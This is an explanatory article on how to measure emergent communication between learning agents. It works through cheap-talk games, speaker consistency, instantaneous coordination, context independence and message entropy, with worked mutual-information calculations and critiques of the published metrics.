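# Measuring whether learned messages carry information and whether agents act on them

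## What there is to measure when agents invent their own signals

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents develop during training without being given a language. Typically, two or more neural networks share a rewarded task and a channel for sending one another symbols. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes symbols that begin with no meaning or rules of use and acquire both as the agents carry out the task. Some researchers study these systems for clues about how human language began. Others study them for a more practical reason, which is that people who supervise machines will want to know what the machines communicate to one another and why they act as they do.

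A transcript full of symbols does not show that the agents are communicating. The speaker (the agent that sends a message) may emit symbols at random, or it may emit informative ones that the listener (the agent that receives the message) ignores. One agent can be both speaker and listener.

### One round of a cheap-talk game

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, worked with about the simplest game in which agents both talk and act. One version uses the payoffs of the Battle of the Sexes, a standard two-player game. Each agent goes either to the opera or to the fight. If both choose the opera, agent 1 earns 2 and agent 2 earns 1; if both choose the fight, the amounts swap; if they end up apart, neither earns anything. A round then runs like this:

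1. Both agents observe the payoff table.
2. A coin toss picks agent 1 to speak first. It sends one of four symbols, say A. Agent 2 receives A and sends a symbol back, say C.
3. With both symbols among their inputs, the agents act at the same moment. Suppose both go to the opera.
4. Agent 1 receives a reward of 2 and agent 2 a reward of 1.

When a reward is better than expected, the learning rule makes the choices that preceded it more likely next time. It applies the same reward to the choice of symbol and the choice of action. Training repeats this over 250,000 episodes, without anyone marking A as the right or wrong symbol to send.

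The payoffs don't depend on the symbols, so Agent 1 could send A and then go to the fight without penalty. Such messages are what economists call cheap talk. They don't bind the sender, and they affect outcomes only through the agents who receive them. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, applied the term to communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same definition for messages between large language models (LLMs).

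Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled cheap talk between a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action is guided by the sender's signal. In equilibrium the sender divides the range of things it might have observed into parts and reports only which part its observation fell in, so the receiver can get coarse information. There is also always an equilibrium that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course, calls babbling, in which the messages are uninformative, so the receiver has no reason to attend to them and the sender has no reason to improve them. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium is uninformative; informative ones need some overlap of interests. In Farrell's case, where the payoffs were like those in the Battle of the Sexes, talk achieved partial coordination but could not achieve complete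 coordination while even a small conflict remained. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, disagreed with two views that economists had tended to assume, one that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the other that it is never credible.

Trained networks don't necessarily reach any of these equilibria, but the theory is still a good reason not to assume that agents use a channel just because they have one.

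### When success at the task is enough

In referential games, the reward alone shows whether the agents are communicating. The speaker sees an object and sends a message, which the listener must use to pick that object out of several candidates. In a version Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the speaker's network receives two photographs, perhaps of a dog and a car, with one marked as the target, and emits a single symbol. The listener's network receives that symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and points to one of them. Both agents earn a reward if it is the target.

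Without the symbol, the listener could only guess, and would be right half the time. Lowe and colleagues call such games non-situated, meaning that the agents' only acts are sending and receiving signals (the guess is the response to a signal). Accuracy reliably above half therefore shows that information passed through the channel, but not what the symbols stand for. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes agents that coordinate well while interpreting the same signals differently.

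In a situated game, agents also take actions that change the world or one another's rewards, so they can succeed without communicating. Lowe and colleagues trained agents on the Battle of the Sexes with the same payoffs in every round. The agents earned an average reward of 1.5, which is what they would earn if they always met (2 for one, 1 for the other). Yet their messages carried no information about what they did. They had adapted directly to each other's behaviour and settled on a fixed choice, a convention that requires no communication.

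Agents can also inform each other through their movements. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in Cleanup, a simulated world where agents collect apples that grow only if some agent cleans a river. In the paper's first experiment, the agents had no message channel. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, so another agent that could not see the apple could infer from the movement that there was one. If such agents also had a symbol channel, they might keep coordinating by movement while the channel carried noise. Agents also have less need to communicate in simple environments. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, gives the example of a grid where agents can only move left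 or right and can often predict each other from past behaviour.

One way to test for communication is to train the agents twice, with and without the channel, and compare rewards. Lowe and colleagues accept a higher reward with the channel as sufficient evidence of communication. Lazaridou and Baroni are less sure, because a channel also adds capacity to the networks, which might help them learn even if no information crosses. Peters and colleagues share this concern. A comparison group with networks of the same size, whose channel delivers random symbols throughout training, would largely separate the two explanations. Even with this control, agents that gain no reward from the channel may still be communicating, since agents without a working channel can earn the same reward by following a convention. And if one training method yields more reward than another, its agents may be better at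 acting rather than at communicating. There is therefore a case for examining the messages themselves in situated games.

### Entropy and mutual information on a small table

Most of the scores for doing so rest on two quantities from information theory. Suppose a speaker in the opera-or-fight game uses only the symbols A and B, and an observer tallies 100 rounds by the symbol it sent and the place it then went:

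| | Opera | Fight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Symbol B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or one bit, and a variable that never changes has an entropy of zero. The speaker in the table goes to each place in half the rounds, so an observer who hasn't seen a symbol has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about where the speaker will go.

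An observer who sees the symbol A knows that the speaker will go to the opera with probability 40/50 = 0.8 and to the fight with probability 0.2. The remaining entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.500 nats. After B the two probabilities are swapped and the entropy is the same, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.500 nats.

Mutual information is the reduction: 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to 0.278 bits.

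The literature more often writes mutual information as a sum over the cells of the table:

I(M; A) = Σ p(m, a) ln [ p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a)) ],

where m is the message and a the action. The fraction compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if message and action were independent. Here independence would put 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the rounds in every cell. Each cell with 40 rounds contributes 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.1880, and each cell with 10 contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.25) = −0.0916. Two of each add up to 0.193 again.

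The mutual information is only 28% of the maximum for this table, even though an observer who bets on the opera after A and the fight after B wins 80 rounds in 100. A speaker would reach the maximum with counts of 50, 0, 0 and 50, while equal counts of 25 would give zero. Swapping the 40s and the 10s changes nothing, which suits an invented code because it has no correct assignment of symbols to places. One limitation is that if the speaker went to the opera in every round, the mutual information would be zero whatever it sent, because there would be no uncertainty about its action to reduce.

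The same calculation works for any pair of columns in the log. An observer can compare the message with what the speaker saw, what the speaker did, or what the listener did next, depending on the question.

### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues sorted the questions under two headings. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages over a run of play depend statistically on its observations or on its actions. Dependence on one of them is enough. An agent shows positive listening if there is at least one message from another agent that changes its behaviour. Formally, the condition is

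‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0,

where π is the listener's policy (the rule its network has learned for choosing actions), o is its observation, m is the message and 0 is a blank message made of zeros. The bars stand for the distance between the two courses of behaviour that an observer should expect.

Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions are very loose and that most agents with a channel will meet them to some degree, so it is more useful to measure the degree. Taken literally, the listening condition would even include an agent that responds differently to silence than to a symbol but treats all symbols the same. Peters and colleagues use the term more broadly still, counting a listener that processes a message and then disregards it. Positive listening here means that the message changes the listener's behaviour, since behaviour is what an observer can measure.

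When communication works, the message carries information and the receiver acts on it. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a hunting game on a 10×10 grid. One agent finds the prey and broadcasts at step 9. Another agent, blind by design, receives the message and reverses direction towards the prey at step 10. This is a single trajectory, but the message probably caused the turn, since a blind agent has little else to react to.

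Signalling can occur without listening. Suppose the speaker from the table, whose symbols match its destination in 80 rounds out of 100, is paired with a listener whose network gives the message inputs a weight of zero. The speaker's messages still carry 0.193 nats about its actions, but the listener would behave identically if they were gibberish. Lowe and colleagues found that informative messages also went unused in practice, in agents they had trained.

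Listening can also occur without signalling. Suppose a speaker chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, regardless of what it sees or does, and the listener goes to the opera on A and to the fight on B. The message has zero mutual information with the speaker's observations and actions, and the full 0.693 nats with the listener's action. Responding to a random message can be useful. With two listeners on the same channel, it would serve as a shared coin toss and send both to the same place.

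The same two questions apply to LLM agents. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) has LLMs exchange numerical messages in strategic games, and counts structured messages as communication only if the receivers' decisions are sensitive to that structure. The decisions varied with features of the messages that other agents had generated, but unstructured noise in the same format did not affect them. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) splits the question about sending into whether the message format can preserve the needed information and whether agents select the relevant evidence to send. It treats whether recipients correctly use what they receive as a separate question.

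### Where the scores came from, and the order in which to use them

Jaques and colleagues proposed the two best-known scores to describe the protocols that resulted when they trained agents with an extra reward for influencing one another, in Cleanup and a second apple-gathering game, Harvest. Speaker consistency (SC) measures how closely a speaker's messages correspond to its own actions, and instantaneous coordination (IC) measures the mutual information between a speaker's message and the listener's next action. A year later, Lowe and colleagues tested scores of this kind. They reviewed the metrics then in use and found that most measured signalling, and that only IC was explicitly designed to measure listening.

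An investigator with a trained pair of agents and a log of their play can most easily start with the speaker, since SC requires only the speaker's messages and actions. The next step is to calculate IC from the same log, using the listener's actions instead of the speaker's. Both results then need a comparison with chance, because even random messages will seem to match actions a little in a finite number of rounds. A log alone cannot show that the message caused the listener's action, as both may depend on something that both agents saw. To test this, the investigator has to change the message while holding everything else fixed. Only after these steps can the investigator interpret the results, including the hard cases where a listener responds to a message and is worse off for it.

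## Scoring whether speakers act on what they say

Researchers have used the name speaker consistency (SC) for more than one formula, and one formula can give zero for the same speaker that another gives its maximum.

### Two formulas for speaker consistency

Jaques and colleagues introduced SC to measure how close a speaker comes to a one-to-one correspondence between symbols and actions. Their score therefore looks in both directions, at how well the symbol predicts the action and how well the action predicts the symbol. For one speaker,

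SC = ½ [ Σ_c (1 − H(a | m = c) / H_max) + Σ_a (1 − H(m | a) / H_max) ].

Here H(a | m = c) is the entropy of the speaker's actions in the rounds where it sent symbol c, and H(m | a) is the entropy of its symbols in the rounds where it took action a. H_max is the largest possible entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of actions for terms about actions and the logarithm of the number of symbols for terms about symbols. A term equals 1 when no uncertainty is left and 0 when every possibility is equally likely.

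Jaques and colleagues describe the score as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula in their supplement sums the terms over all symbols, actions and agents. With five agents and nine symbols, the settings of their best communicating agents in Cleanup, the action terms alone could total 22.5 after halving. The score stays between 0 and 1 only if each sum is read as an average, so the calculations below use averages.

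Lowe and colleagues define SC as I(m; a), the mutual information between the speaker's message and its own action. They estimate it by having the trained agents play test games (typically 1,000) and counting how often each agent's symbols occur with each of its actions.

The speaker from the 100-round table, with counts of 40, 10, 10 and 40, has a mutual information of 0.193 nats. The entropy of its action after symbol A is 0.500 nats, which gives a term of 1 − 0.500/0.693 = 0.278 in the normalised score. The table is symmetrical, so the terms for symbol B, the opera and the fight are also 0.278. Their average equals the mutual information divided by its maximum (0.193/0.693), but only because the speaker uses both symbols and both actions equally often. The example therefore only seems to support a footnote in which Lowe and colleagues call the score of Jaques and colleagues a normalised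 version of their own.

### A speaker that always does the same thing

Suppose a speaker goes to the opera in all 100 rounds and tosses a coin to choose between messages A and B. The mutual information between its messages and its actions is 0, as it is for any speaker that always takes the same action.

The normalised score is 0.5. After A the speaker always goes to the opera, so the entropy of its action is zero and the term is 1; the same is true after B. In the other direction, the opera leaves A and B equally likely, so that term is 0. The fight never occurs and has no entropy to calculate, so it drops out. Averaging 1 and 0 gives 0.5. (The formula doesn't cover actions that never occur. A program that treated the missing entropy as zero would count the fight as perfectly consistent and report 0.75.)

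If the speaker also sends A in every round, the normalised score rises to 1.0. The mutual information is still 0.

A little algebra shows where the extra points come from. Let the averages weight each symbol and action by how often it occurs, and write n_a and n_m for the numbers of available actions and symbols. The average entropy of the action once the symbol is known is then H(a) − I(m; a), by the definition of mutual information, and likewise for the symbol. Substituting both into the formula gives

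SC = ½ [ (1 − H(a)/ln n_a) + (1 − H(m)/ln n_m) ] + ½ I(m; a) [ 1/ln n_a + 1/ln n_m ].

The part with I(m; a) is rescaled mutual information. The rest measures only how repetitive the speaker's actions and symbols are, and it would be the same if the messages were unrelated to the actions. The coin-tossing speaker's entire score of 0.5 comes from repeating its action.

Unweighted averages, the more literal reading of the formula, add another distortion because they count a rare symbol as much as a common one. For example, a speaker might send A in 98 rounds, going to the opera in 49 and to the fight in 49, and send B in the other two, going to the opera both times. Its messages carry 0.014 nats about its actions, but its normalised score is 0.69 with unweighted averages and 0.45 with weighted ones. Both scores are well above the 0.278 of the speaker from the table, whose symbols let an observer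 predict its action in 80 rounds out of 100.

Jaques and colleagues found higher SC in agents trained with a reward for influence than in ordinary agents, and took it as a sign that the messages had become more meaningful. The messages may have become more meaningful, but SC would also have been higher if the agents had only become more repetitive.

Mutual information is the safer choice for this reason, though it has an awkward scale. It can't exceed the entropy of the action, so its ceiling is 0.693 nats with two actions and 2.079 with eight. An SC of 0.5 nats is therefore 72% of the maximum in the smallest games that Lowe and colleagues used and 24% in the largest. To compare games, one can divide by the entropy that the speaker's actions actually have:

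I(m; a) / H(a) = 1 − H(a | m) / H(a).

Peters and colleagues list a score of this form under the name effectiveness, with features of the input in place of actions. (They describe lower values as better, but in their printed formula higher values mean that the message removes more uncertainty.) For the speaker that always goes to the opera, the calculation gives zero divided by zero, which is reasonable because its actions never vary and so there is nothing for a message to predict.

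### Swapping the labels

If the speaker in the table swapped symbols A and B, the mutual information would stay at 0.193 nats and the normalised score at 0.278, because neither formula depends on what a symbol is supposed to mean.

That suits an invented code, but it means SC measures regularity, not truthfulness. If the symbols are English words, a speaker that always does the opposite of what it announces, going to the fight after "opera" and to the opera after "fight", gets the maximum score on both formulas. A speaker that keeps its word in 80% of rounds scores the same as one that keeps it in 20%, and a speaker that keeps it in exactly half gets the lowest score.

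Jaques and colleagues argue that lying brings a speaker no advantage when agents meet repeatedly, since an unreliable speaker loses its influence over the listener. This is plausible if the speaker's messages are erratic. But a speaker that always does the opposite of what it says is predictable, and a listener that has learned the reversal can use its messages as well as honest ones.

When words have an agreed meaning, an investigator measuring honesty should calculate the share of rounds in which the speaker's action matched its word. That share is 80% for one speaker and 20% for the other. An invented code has no agreed meanings to check actions against, though whether regular use gives a signal meaning is a separate question.

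### Messages about something other than the next action

Messages can carry information even when SC is low. Lowe and colleagues treat SC as sufficient but not necessary for positive signalling, because a speaker may be reporting something it saw or did earlier. They also mention messages meant to get another agent to act. Such requests may be unrelated to what the speaker does next.

In some games, speaker consistency (SC) can't be calculated. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a speaker and a listener to add two handwritten digits. The speaker saw one digit and sent one of 20 symbols to the listener, which saw the other digit and had to name the sum of the two digits. The speaker did nothing except send the symbol, so there was no other action to compare the symbol with.

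Their other environment, Treasure Hunt, is a harder case because the speaker does move. The finder can easily see where the treasure is but can't reach it, while the collector can reach it but would have to search four tunnels without help. The finder sends one of five symbols at every step. In a typical successful run, it went to the rightmost tunnel and spent the rest of the episode reporting whether the treasure was there. When it sent one particular symbol, the treasure was in that tunnel about 75% of the time.

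If the four tunnels were equally likely beforehand, an observer would start with ln 4 = 1.386 nats of uncertainty about the treasure's location. After that symbol, the probabilities that Eccles and colleagues report (0.06, 0.05, 0.14 and 0.75) leave 0.81 nats. Yet a finder that has settled beside one tunnel may move much the same way whatever it reports. The mutual information between its messages and its actions would then be close to zero, and the normalised score might be high only because the finder stays put.

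SC can also miss messages about plans. An agent in Cleanup might send a symbol as it sets off for the river and begin cleaning ten steps later. Its next action after sending the symbol is a step to the left, which it also takes at many other times. Lowe and colleagues point out that their SC covers only the relationship between a message and the next action, and that a message may also consist of several symbols sent over time.

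A speaker's code may also depend on the situation. If the speaker sends A before choosing the opera under one payoff table and before choosing the fight under another, pooling the rounds can produce equal counts in every cell and an SC of zero. Tallying the rounds separately for each payoff table would reveal the relationship.

Researchers can handle most of these cases by comparing the message with the speaker's observation, an earlier action, or the action ten steps later instead. To do this, they must guess what the messages are about, and each additional guess makes a chance match more likely.

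### Relating the message to everything before it

Eccles and colleagues avoid the guessing by comparing the message with the speaker's whole trajectory. They define the trajectory x_t as everything the agent has experienced up to step t: its observations, its actions and the messages exchanged. The quantity is

I(m_t; x_t) = H(m_t) − H(m_t | x_t).

It is large when the speaker uses a variety of symbols overall but has little choice left once its history is fixed.

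A tally can't estimate this, because in any sizeable environment almost no history occurs twice. Eccles and colleagues use the speaker's network instead. It outputs a probability for every symbol at each step, so they can calculate H(m_t | x_t) exactly. They then average those probabilities over a batch of play and take the entropy of the average as H(m_t). Suppose the network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1 after half of all histories, and the reverse after the other half. The average is 0.5 for each symbol, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The entropy at any one step is 0.325 nats, so the message carries the difference, 0.368 nats of information about the trajectory. An investigator who has only a log of symbols can't do this calculation directly.

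Peters and colleagues present this formula as speaker consistency (SC) and credit it to Jaques and colleagues, but it matches the equation of Eccles and colleagues, not the entropy score in the supplement of Jaques and colleagues. It therefore helps to check which of three quantities a paper reports as SC.

The trajectory variant and SC as mutual information detect different things, so neither can replace the other. The trajectory variant detects reports of past observations and past actions without the user having to specify which to look for. It also detects plans that follow from what the speaker has already experienced, but it misses an announcement that the speaker makes at random and then carries out. Suppose a speaker tosses a coin to choose A or B, and its own symbol is among its inputs when it acts, as in the games of Lowe and colleagues. If it goes to the opera after A and to the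 fight after B, the trajectory variant gives zero, because the message is independent of everything that came before it. SC as mutual information gives 0.693 nats, the maximum.

A high value also doesn't show what the message is about. The symbols might track the speaker's position in a corridor, or how many steps have passed. Eccles and colleagues note that much of the information in an agent's state doesn't help with the task, and that most speakers that maximise this quantity would not earn high rewards.

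They used it as a training aid. Directly maximising the mutual information led to poor solutions, so they rewarded a high overall entropy together with a moderate entropy at each step, typically about half the maximum. The digit-summing agents learned to communicate in 98% of 50 runs with this addition and in none without it. In Treasure Hunt the share rose from 28% to 84%. The improvement in reward is evidence that the method works, but a high trajectory score in the same agents would be much weaker evidence of communication, because training pushed them towards a high score.

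### Context independence and message entropy

Two further scores deal with how a speaker uses its vocabulary. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, had a speaker describe tasks such as collecting two yellow blocks to a listener on a 5×5 grid. They wanted to know whether each symbol kept its use from one message to the next, so that the symbol for yellow would be the same for one yellow block as for three. Their score, context independence, compares symbols with a list of concepts such as colours and numbers:

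CI = (1/|C|) Σ_c p(v_c | c) × p(c | v_c).

C is the set of concepts and |C| its size. For each concept c, v_c is the symbol v with the highest p(c | v). The score is the average of p(v_c | c) × p(c | v_c) over all concepts. It reaches 1 if every concept has its own symbol.

Since a message contains several symbols and a task several concepts, each symbol has to be matched to a concept. Bogin and colleagues took 1,000 episodes and estimated the probabilities with IBM model 1, a machine translation method that aligns the words of one language with those of another. One of their agents' languages used "7, 6" for one yellow block, "7, 0" for two yellow blocks and "2, 0" for two red ones, so 7 went with yellow, 2 with red and 0 with two. The symbol for blue varied, with 8 in some messages and 9 in another. This language scored 0.74.

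A message can be fully informative and still score badly on context independence. For comparison, Bogin and colleagues gave every task its own fixed but random sequence of symbols. A listener learned to complete practically all tasks from these sequences, even with eight colours and three numbers. Yet their context independence was between 0.09 and 0.17 in the three settings measured, because the individual symbols had no stable use.

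Synonyms also lower context independence. Suppose a speaker uses A and B equally often before going to the opera, and C and D equally often before going to the fight. Its symbols predict its actions perfectly. But if the two places are the concepts, p(opera | A) is 1 and p(A | opera) is 0.5, so the context independence is 0.5. Lowe and colleagues call context independence more restrictive than SC for this reason. This is true when SC is measured as mutual information, which is at its maximum for this speaker. The normalised score of Jaques and colleagues also falls, to 0.75, because it also measures one-to-one correspondence.

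Context independence can be used only when the data come with features that can serve as concepts, as Brandizzi (2023) points out in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*. Its values also depend on the number of symbols and concepts, so Bogin and colleagues compare only setups where both are equal. Random messages score above zero. If a speaker picks symbols at random and all symbols and concepts are equally common, the score is 1 divided by the product of their numbers, or 0.25 with two of each.

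Message entropy is simpler still. Researchers usually calculate it for a given input and take a low value as a sign that the speaker describes that input consistently. Brandizzi takes this consistency to show some kind of communication protocol. But a speaker that sends the message A for every input has an entropy of zero and communicates nothing. Lowe and colleagues conclude that message entropy measures neither signalling nor listening, though it can help diagnose what a speaker is doing. It becomes informative when high entropy across all inputs is found together with low entropy for each input. The difference between the two is again the mutual information.

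Here are the scores for several speakers in the opera-or-fight game. For context independence, the concepts are the two places, excluding any where the speaker never goes. Message entropy is the average entropy of the message given the speaker's action.

| Speaker | SC, mutual information (nats) | SC, normalised | Context independence | Message entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol for each place, always followed | 0.693 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
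| Counts of 40, 10, 10 and 40 | 0.193 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.500 |
| The same with the labels swapped | 0.193 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.500 |
| Two synonyms for each place | 0.693 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Random symbol, random place | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| Random symbol, always the opera | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Always A, always the opera | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows differ only in the mutual-information column. The other three scores don't distinguish a speaker that announces every move from one that repeats itself.

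### Choosing a measure

Brandizzi argues that no single metric is best and that the choice depends on the research question. Lowe and colleagues likewise advise measuring whatever quantities matter in the given environment. In practice, this means listing what the speaker knows that the listener doesn't, and what the speaker can decide, before calculating anything.

In the opera-or-fight game, both agents see the payoffs, so the speaker mainly has its own choice left to signal. The natural measure is therefore speaker consistency (SC), computed as the mutual information between the speaker's messages and its actions. Reporting the entropy of the actions alongside SC lets a reader distinguish a speaker whose messages are uninformative from one that always takes the same action. In the digit game, the speaker has only its digit to report, so the right comparison is between the symbol it sends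 and that digit.

Cleanup is less clear-cut, because a speaker might signal that it is about to clean, that it has just cleaned, or that apples have appeared where the listener can't see them. If the investigator has access to the network, the trajectory variant is a good place to start. A value near zero rules out reports of anything the speaker has experienced and leaves only announcements chosen at random, which SC can detect if the speaker acts on them at once. A high value justifies the extra work of tallying the symbols against the next action, earlier actions and the position of the apples to find out which of these the messages track. Context independence is worth adding only if the question is whether individual symbols have stable uses and synonyms would count as a defect.

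## Scoring whether listeners respond

Instantaneous coordination (IC) is calculated like speaker consistency (SC), but with the listener's next action in place of the speaker's own, so it takes the listener's behaviour into account. Peters and colleagues describe both scores as fairly well established but less frequently used than measures of what messages stand for. Instead of using IC, *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures listening by how much more reward the agents earn when they can communicate.

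### Two forms of instantaneous coordination

Write m_t for the speaker's message at step t, a_t for the speaker's action at that step, and b_{t+1} for the listener's action one step later. Jaques and colleagues defined IC in two forms:

message to next action: I(m_t; b_{t+1})

action to next action: I(a_t; b_{t+1}).

The one-step delay is there because a symbol sent in Cleanup or Harvest reaches the other agents at the next step. In Lowe and colleagues' one-round games, both agents speak before they act, so the message is paired with the listener's action in the same round.

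The action form doesn't need a message channel. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) uses it for agents without one, because an agent's action determines its next position, which its teammates can see. In a game with a channel, calculating both forms is useful. If the action form is high and the message form is near zero, the agents may be coordinating by watching each other move, as with the agent in Cleanup that moved only when it was going after an apple.

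### From a log of play to a score

For one speaker and one listener, the calculation is the same as for the mutual-information version of SC, except that it counts how often each symbol is paired with each next action by the listener. Dividing these counts by the number of steps gives the average frequencies used in the formula.

Suppose the listener's choices in the opera-or-fight game over 100 rounds were these:

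| | Listener goes to the opera | Listener goes to the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker sent A | 45 | 5 |
| Speaker sent B | 15 | 35 |

The listener goes to the opera in 60 rounds, so its action has an entropy of 0.673 nats. That falls to 0.325 after A and 0.611 after B, an average of 0.468. IC is the difference between 0.673 and 0.468, which is 0.205 nats.

With more than two agents, each pair of speaker and listener has its own score. Jaques and colleagues used five agents, which makes 20 pairs, and reported the largest score. That shows whether any pair was coordinating, which was their question, but not how much the group coordinated as a whole. If one pair scored 0.205 nats and the other 19 scored zero, the maximum would be 0.205 and the mean 0.010. Taking a maximum also pushes the score upwards by chance, so any comparison with random messages should use their maximum over all pairs too.

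Like SC, IC has a ceiling that depends on the game. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) notes that mutual information can't exceed the smaller of the two entropies, and normalises a signalling score by that smaller entropy. *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (2020) divides by the average of the two entropies instead and calls the result listening consistency. The choice matters when there are synonyms. If a listener goes to the opera after A or B and to the fight after C or D, and all four symbols are equally common, its IC is 0.693 nats. Dividing by the smaller entropy gives 1, but dividing by the average gives only 0.67, even though the listener responds perfectly.

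Jaques and colleagues note that both forms of IC cover only two consecutive steps, so, like SC, they miss messages that take several symbols to send. For training, Eccles and colleagues extended a related measure to cover the influence of all the speaker's earlier messages on a single action. A high IC isn't necessarily desirable. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 241 people play the cooperative card game Hanabi with various AI partners and rate them. They related the ratings to IC with a curve that peaks at intermediate values, because they expected very high IC to come with less coordination over several turns.

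### What Jaques and colleagues found in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues compared two sets of agents with the same kind of channel. The baseline agents learned what to send from the game's reward alone. The others earned an extra reward when their messages shifted another agent's action probabilities. The best influence-trained models used nine symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. In Cleanup, the best setting rewarded the part of the network that chose the symbols only for influence.

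The baseline agents had almost no IC, meaning they showed little sign of a listener reliably taking a particular action after a speaker sent a particular symbol. The influence-trained agents had high IC, but only when Jaques and colleagues limited the analysis to steps where influence was at or above its mean. An agent's influence exceeded its own mean in fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues concluded that listeners attend to a speaker selectively, when it benefits them.

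Looking at those steps separately is useful because pooling all steps can hide listening that is rare but completely reliable. Suppose a listener follows the symbol on one step in ten and tosses a coin on the rest. On the steps where it listens, IC is 0.693 nats. But it matches the symbol on only 55% of all steps, so IC over the whole log is 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the maximum. The low overall IC of the influence-trained agents is therefore weak evidence that they ignore messages.

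The rule for selecting steps is a problem because it depends on the message. Suppose a listener is near apples on half the steps and near the river on the other half, and the speaker sends A, B or C at random. Near the apples, the listener collects one with probability 0.99 if it receives A and 0.90 otherwise. Near the river, it cleans with probability 0.99 if it receives B and 0.90 otherwise. The messages make only a small difference, and IC over the whole log is 0.003 nats.

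Influence is above average only when the listener receives A near the apples or B near the river. If an investigator keeps only those steps, the listener collects after A and cleans after B 99% of the time, and IC rises to 0.637 nats. Yet if the speaker had sent C on those same steps, the listener would have done the same thing 90% of the time. Most of the score comes from the listener's location, because in the selected steps A is always received near the apples and B near the river.

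It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Cleanup or Harvest. Applying the same selection to the baseline agents would give some idea of how much of the rise the selection alone can produce. It would be better to choose the steps by something other than the message, such as whether apples have just appeared outside the listener's view. With the current selection, the influence values used to pick the steps are better evidence of listening than the IC calculated on those steps, because they compare the listener's response to different messages in the same situation.

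### A listener that obeys and scores zero

IC can also be zero when a listener uses every message. Suppose the speaker announces where it is going, A for the opera and B for the fight, and always keeps its word. In half the rounds the payoffs reward the agents for meeting, so the listener should match the message. In the other half they reward the agents for staying apart, so it should do the opposite. The listener sees the payoffs and gets it right every time:

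| | Opera | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rounds, A | 25 | 0 |
| Matching rounds, B | 0 | 25 |
| Opposing rounds, A | 0 | 25 |
| Opposing rounds, B | 25 | 0 |
| All rounds, A | 25 | 25 |
| All rounds, B | 25 | 25 |

IC uses only the bottom two rows. The listener goes to each place equally often after either symbol, so IC is 0.

As with a speaker whose code depends on the payoffs, the remedy is to score each context (everything the listener observes besides the message) separately, and then average:

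I(m; b | c) = Σ_c p(c) I(m; b | c = c),

where p(c) is the share of rounds with context c. This is conditional mutual information, which *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) describes as the correlation that remains beyond a third variable. In the matching rounds the message removes all the uncertainty about the listener's action, which is 0.693 nats, and in the opposing rounds it does so again. The average is 0.693 nats, the maximum.

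An even split lowers the score the most, but other splits lower it too. If 80% of the rounds called for matching and 20% for the opposite, the same obedient listener would have an IC of 0.193 nats.

Lowe and colleagues use random payoffs to show that IC can miss an agent's reliance on messages. They imagine a game with two actions, in which every payoff is drawn anew from a normal distribution each round and agent 1 always signals truthfully what it will do. Agent 2 should then choose the best response, which depends on the payoffs. Over many rounds, each action is the best response equally often whatever the message was, so IC is 0 in expectation even though agent 2 relies on the message.

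The conditional score is lower in their example than in the match-or-oppose game. Because the payoffs are independent and random, in half of all rounds agent 2 has one action that is best whatever agent 1 does, so the message makes no difference. If agent 1 chooses its action by tossing a coin, the conditional mutual information averages 0.347 nats, which fairly reflects that agent 2 needs the message only half the time.

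### A listener that ignores the message and scores the maximum

Now suppose both agents can see the weather, which is sunny in half the rounds and rainy in the other half. The speaker sends A when it is sunny and B when it rains. The listener goes to the park when it is sunny and to the cinema when it rains, and its network gives the message inputs a weight of zero. In 100 rounds, A precedes the park 50 times and B the cinema 50 times. IC is 0.693 nats, the maximum, even though the listener would have done the same if the speaker had sent nothing.

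Lowe and colleagues list IC as sufficient but not necessary for positive listening. The weather example is a counterexample to sufficiency. Their definition of positive listening requires that some message change the listener's behaviour while its observation stays the same, and no message changes this listener's behaviour. The claim also fits poorly with their warning elsewhere in the paper that listening is difficult to detect from observed behaviour without intervening. Their argument about random payoffs shows why IC isn't necessary, but they give no corresponding argument for sufficiency.

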